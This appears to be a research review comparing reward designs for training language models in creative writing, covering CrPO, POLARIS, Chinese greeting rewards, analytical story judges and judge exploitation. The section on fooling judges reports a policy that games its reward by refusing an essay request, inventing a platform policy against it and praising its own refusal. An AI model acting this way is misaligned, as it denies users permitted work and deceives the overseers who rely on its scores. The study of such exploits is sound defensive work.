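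### What CrPO changed

Ismayilzada and colleagues used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They first trained each model to imitate 5,275 highly rated responses, then trained one copy with ordinary DPO and others with different CrPO weights, all on the same pairs. Only the weighting differed between DPO and CrPO, so comparing them is a good test of its effect.

The test set had 15 new prompts, nine of which were for poems and sentence completion, two kinds of task that the preference pairs did not cover. The model trained with the novelty signal scored highest on novelty, and the same was true of diversity, surprise and quality. Adding the quality signal to one of the other three raised quality but lowered the score that the other signal targeted. Ordinary DPO on the MuCE pairs already beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on novelty, diversity and surprise,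 so much of the change came from the creativity ratings rather than the extra signals.

The outputs differ in content as well as in score. Asked to finish a sentence that starts "At a sleepover we", GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all wrote about building a fort out of pillows or blankets. The CrPO model trained for novelty wrote about guests who tried to break a record for not speaking and found that they could hear each other's thoughts. The one trained for surprise wrote about guests who operated on each other to implant "a permanent adrenaline gland".

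These results show that the training worked as designed, but they are weaker evidence of originality because the evaluation reused the training metrics. Gibberish, for example, would still get a high surprise score. The quality test used a reward model trained on the MuCE pairs, which record creativity, so a high "quality" score means that people would probably find the response creative. It can't show that the policy stayed correct, coherent or useful while becoming more original.

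Ismayilzada and colleagues also varied the injection weights from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5, averaging three training runs at each setting. For most signals, a weight of 0.5 gave the largest improvement, and higher weights added little or made the results slightly worse. Quality scores peaked at a weight of 1. A plateau is expected if only one signal is active, because raising its weight from 0.5 to 2 multiplies every pair's loss by four without changing the pairs' relative importance, and commonly used optimisers largely cancel this uniform scaling. The weights should matter more when a developer combines several signals, because they then change which pairs count most.

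NoveltyBench, a test from another research group, is a more independent check. A model answers each of 100 prompts ten times, and a classifier trained on human judgments groups the answers that are effectively the same. The novelty score is the number of groups. The CrPO models had the highest novelty scores on the benchmark's leaderboard in 2025. This is good evidence that they gave more varied answers, but the ten answers to a prompt can differ from one another without any of them being original.

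NoveltyBench also has a quality score, which credits only the first answer in each group and gives that answer less credit the later it appears. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would get only about 22% of the maximum. The version trained only by imitation scored somewhat higher than the CrPO models, even though its answers were less varied. This agrees with the trade-off in the main test.

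### Human judges and unsafe output

For the human test, 15 people recruited online compared a CrPO response with one from another model and chose the more creative, without knowing that machines had written both. The test used four prompts, all for sentence completion. It compared five CrPO versions with four other models: one trained only by imitation, one trained with ordinary DPO, the original Llama model and GPT-4o.

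The version trained on novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four opponents, and the version also trained on quality did slightly worse. People were asked to focus on "how original, unique, and innovative the idea feels", so they may have given little credit for quality.

There were 320 comparisons, or 16 per pairing if they were evenly divided. A model with no real advantage would win at least 12 of 16 about 4% of the time, so a small lead over a particular opponent is weak evidence that one model is better. Agreement between the raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46. The researchers also used only the four responses from each model to each prompt that had the highest total of automatic novelty, diversity, surprise and quality scores. The raters therefore never saw typical output, and the responses they judged may have suited the metrics better than usual.

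While examining outputs, Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that CrPO models were more likely to produce unsafe or toxic responses, even to harmless prompts, but they did not measure how often this happened. This may be partly because MuCE includes tests of malevolent creativity, in which people come up with ideas such as how to take revenge on someone. These tests supply 424 of the preference pairs, or about 1%. A highly original act of sabotage is a good response to such a test. CrPO gives it extra weight, and none of CrPO's four signals measures safety. But ordinary DPO used the same pairs, so counting unsafe outputs from both methods would help show whether the weighting made the problem worse.

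### Story training with a detailed rubric

Rajendhran and colleagues used separate scores more directly. Their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each story on the six good properties and ten faults described earlier, and the total score was the main part of the reward. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, for about 48 hours on prompts reconstructed from 1,388 published stories.

The full method, POLARIS, also adds the published story to each group of five stories the policy generates. Human stories usually scored higher, so they gave the policy a better example to learn from even when its own five had similar scores. The researchers compared POLARIS with ordinary GRPO using the same rubric, and with supervised fine-tuning that only imitated the published stories. GPT-5.4 then scored new stories on the training rubric, which allows scores from −159 to 108.

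| Model | All story lengths | Requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 18.5 | −11.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −60.6 | −71.2 |
| GRPO with the rubric | 49.7 | 37.7 |
| POLARIS | 52.1 | 44.1 |

Across all lengths, GRPO with the rubric accounts for 31.2 of the 33.6 points that POLARIS gained. This shows that a detailed judge can train a small model to write stories that another judge prefers. But both successful methods used the rubric, and nobody trained a third model on a single overall score from Gemini. An overall score might have produced most of the improvement, since a judge can mark a story down for clichés and incoherence without naming them.

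People also preferred the trained model, POLARIS, to the original. Two experienced editors or writers rated 60 pieces on several attributes without knowing which model had written each one. POLARIS won 67.5% of its comparisons with the original model, counting ties as half a win, and 51.2% against a model three times its size. It often scored higher than the larger model on originality and risk but tended to score lower on coherence and prose craft. Separate ratings can reveal such trade-offs, although Rajendhran and colleagues treat these differences as descriptive because the sample is small.

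The next table shows scores from GPT-5.4 on EQ-Bench Longform, a different rubric with 12 properties scored from 0 to 20. The last two rows combine all 12 into a score out of 100.

| Property | Before training | POLARIS | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent (higher is better) | 7.7 | 11.9 | 2.7 |
| Unsurprising or uncreative (lower is better) | 8.9 | 4.5 | 16.4 |
| Purple prose (lower is better) | 15.5 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
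| Forced poetry or metaphor (lower is better) | 17.4 | 16.3 | 1.4 |
| Total with the benchmark's usual formula | 32.2 | 45.7 | 41.9 |
| Total with equal weights | 42.6 | 59.8 | 26.0 |

The POLARIS stories became less predictable and more coherent. The same judge gave all the scores, so part of this improvement could be a halo effect. Purple prose hardly improved, even though the training rubric penalized it. The total score rose, which would have hidden this lack of improvement if purple prose had not been scored separately.

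The final column shows how the combination rule can give a failed model a high score. Supervised fine-tuning had made the model write badly and far too much. But its prose was so plain that it contained almost no forced metaphors, and the benchmark's usual formula gives that property five times the normal weight. The failed model therefore scored higher than the original and nearly as high as POLARIS. Rajendhran and colleagues traced the error to that one property and switched to equal weights. The cause would have been much harder to find from the totals alone.

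### Chinese greetings and a pass-or-fail reward

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to write greetings like those companies and individuals in China send for occasions such as the Spring Festival. People often look online for fresh wording for these greetings. The study's rubric scores each greeting from 1 to 3 on five attributes: language quality and creativity (30% each), emotional resonance and cultural appropriateness (15% each), and richness of content (10%). A greeting passes if its weighted average is at least 2.

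This rule discards most of what the separate scores contain. A greeting with the lowest score for creativity, the highest for language and a 2 for everything else averages exactly 2:

0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2

It passes, and so does one with the creativity and language scores swapped. A greeting with top marks throughout also passes. If a policy's reward depends only on pass or fail, it gets the same reward for all three and does not learn to prefer any of them.

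Wei and colleagues compared two rewards. The first came from a reward model that gave each greeting a continuous score. It was trained on 7,896 preference pairs, which language-model agents had produced by arguing for and against each response. The second came from a language-model judge that followed written principles and returned only 0 or 1. The researchers improved the judge's instructions by analysing its mistakes and by having another model write bad greetings that were hard to recognise as bad.

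Human evaluators then assessed the trained models' greetings. The table shows the share that passed.

| Training | Popular occasions | Less common occasions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Judge's reward only | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then judge's reward | 93.0% | 90.2% |

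Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge is the better source of reward. The judge produced the best model, and without supervised fine-tuning the reward model's training failed to converge. But when both methods started from the fine-tuned model, the reward model did better by 1.6 and 1.0 percentage points. Every percentage in the results is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 greetings per test. With that many, differences of one or two points could easily be chance.

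Both rewards reached the policy as one number, so the experiment doesn't compare separate scores with an overall score. The rewards also differed in their training data, the model that gave them and the number of possible scores. It is also unclear from the pass rates whether the greetings became more creative. Human evaluators scored creativity separately, but the improvement could have come entirely from better language. Publishing the five averages for each model would help answer this question.

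### Story judges that explain their choices

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, come closest to comparing an attribute-by-attribute analysis with a single score. They are a different group from the one that multiplied quality by diversity. Their judge model reads two continuations of a story, writes an analysis of coherence, originality, emotional engagement and other attributes, then picks the better continuation. They built it from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using choices by professional screenwriters and pairs on which several language models agreed.

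For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary reward model of the same size that gave only a score. They then trained two story-writing models of the same kind with the same reinforcement learning method, one using the ordinary reward model and the other using the analytical judge. On 300 new prompts, people preferred the model trained with the analytical judge 62.7% of the time.

The result is encouraging, but separate attributes may not explain it. On 500 pairs labelled by screenwriters, the analytical judge picked the preferred continuation 68.3% of the time, while the ordinary reward model did so only 54.1% of the time, barely better than chance. A policy would probably learn more from the more accurate judge even if neither mentioned originality. The analytical judge could also reason before choosing. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the attributes by adding a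 judge that wrote an equally long analysis without dividing it into attributes.

The policy never received the analysis either. The training method chose one story at random from each group as a reference. The judge compared the others with it, and each got +1 if it was better or −1 if it was worse. A story that won for its originality therefore earned the same reward as one that won for its coherence. The attributes could have helped the judge choose well, but the reward didn't show the policy which of them to improve.

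Ordinary reward models seem to have particular trouble with creativity. *STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested existing reward models and language-model judges on 1,133 sets of four stories. In each set, one story was preferred, and the researchers had identified the attribute that most distinguished it from the others. The best judge, GPT-4o, found the preferred story 66.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The models generally did better when the main difference was fluency than when it was creativity or characterisation.

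A policy trained with such a reward model would probably get clearer feedback about smooth prose than about new ideas. Xia and colleagues built a better reward model from about 100,000 preference pairs, which improved results on creativity in particular. Each pair had only an overall label, so more suitable data can help even without separate ratings. They used the model to choose the best of several finished stories, not to train a policy.

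### When a policy learns to fool its judge

A policy trained on a language model's scores can earn reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the developers of GDPO, studied how this happens in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of good judgment and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They then used the small judges' scores as the reward for training other models and used the large model to evaluate the results.

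When a small judge gave its score immediately, policies trained with it eventually scored close to the maximum of 9 from that judge, while their scores from the large judge fell. Increasing the small judge from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters only delayed the problem. A penalty for moving away from the original policy did not prevent it.

Detailed criteria did not prevent this exploitation either. The large judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the researchers gave these rubrics to the 14-billion-parameter judge. Before fine-tuning, the rubrics raised its agreement with the large judge from 0.42 to 0.61 (Krippendorff's alpha). After fine-tuning, they raised it only from 0.88 to 0.90, and the policy still learned to exploit the judge. The experiment shows that a judge can agree closely with a better one on ordinary responses and still be a poor reward, because training leads the policy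 to produce very unusual ones. It doesn't test separate scores, since the judge gave a single score despite having several criteria.

Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring earned high scores from the large judge too, but the researchers found that one of them, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, had learned an elaborate trick. Asked for an essay about changing one's habits, it refused and claimed that platform policy prohibited writing essays. It then printed a false marker for the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct and invented a policy that banned exactly what the user had requested. All 100 responses the researchers inspected used this strategy.

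The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated this policy's output above that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The policy therefore ranked above Gemini 2.5 and just above DeepSeek-R1. A developer relying on the benchmark would have concluded that a small model had become an excellent creative writer.

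Separate scores could make some kinds of exploitation easier to spot. If a policy raises its total score by becoming stranger while its quality falls, separate curves for originality and quality will show the decline that a single curve would hide. In the POLARIS experiment, scores for each property made the failure of supervised fine-tuning easy to diagnose. But separate scores can only reveal faults that the rubric covers. The rubric used by Rajendhran and colleagues didn't measure purple prose until they added a penalty for it.

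Separate scores would help much less against the false policy. A judge misled into treating the refusal as correct may give it full marks for helpfulness and correctness, and perhaps for originality. The most visible sign could be a higher correlation between originality and quality scores, because text that persuades the judge that a response is excellent overall should affect both, like the general impression in the model of the halo effect. A sudden rise in the correlation during training would be a reason to read some outputs. But once every response gets the maximum on every scale, the scores no longer vary and the correlation can't be calculated.

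Scores from different sources would give better protection. Refusals that follow the same pattern should have similar meanings, so a measure of how much responses to different prompts differ in meaning might fall sharply even while the judge's originality scores rose. A developer should keep at least one such measure out of the reward, because the policy will otherwise learn to satisfy it too. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests which known tricks a policy will exploit when trained against a particular judge, so developers can screen judges before using them. For an originality judge, the tricks to test should include extra detail, self-praise and invented requirements.

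### The missing control

To test whether separate ratings improve a policy, researchers would need the same people to rate the same responses in different formats, then train the same model on each set of ratings. None of these experiments did this. The simplest version would compare an overall choice with separate scores for originality and quality. Separate scores require twice as many answers from raters, so a third set of ratings would control for that difference.

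| Version | What each rater gives | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Single overall label | One overall score per response | The usual method |
| Repeated overall label | Two overall scores per response, on different days | The benefit of having more ratings |
| Separate scores | One score for originality and one for quality, on different days | – |

If separate scores work better than a single overall label but no better than repeated overall labels, the benefit probably came from reducing noise. Half the raters should start with the overall question and half with the separate ones, since rating originality first might change what they look for later. Everything else should be the same in all three versions, including the prompts, the number of training pairs, the starting model and the algorithm.

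The researchers would also have to decide how to combine originality and quality, and the choice affects what the experiment tests. If they fit the weights to the raters' overall scores, all three versions aim at the same goal, so a better policy would suggest that people judge more accurately when they consider one attribute at a time. If they choose a high weight for originality, the policy will probably become more original, but partly because they asked for more originality. That result would still be useful, since control over the balance is a main reason for collecting separate scores. Running the experiment with both weightings would separate the two effects.

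New raters should judge the finished policies on originality, quality and overall preference, without knowing which policy wrote each text. The test would need to be larger than the one for CrPO. Detecting a true win rate of 60% four times out of five takes about 190 comparisons between two policies, and detecting one of 55% takes about 780. The effect could well be that small, because most pairs will probably have the same winner in every version of the preference data.

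A cheaper first step would be to replace the human raters with a language-model judge. Rajendhran and colleagues spent just under $500 on each training run, including the judge. At that price, someone could train six models for about $3,000, three with Gemini's rubric scores and three with a single overall score from Gemini for the same kind of story. People could then compare the results.
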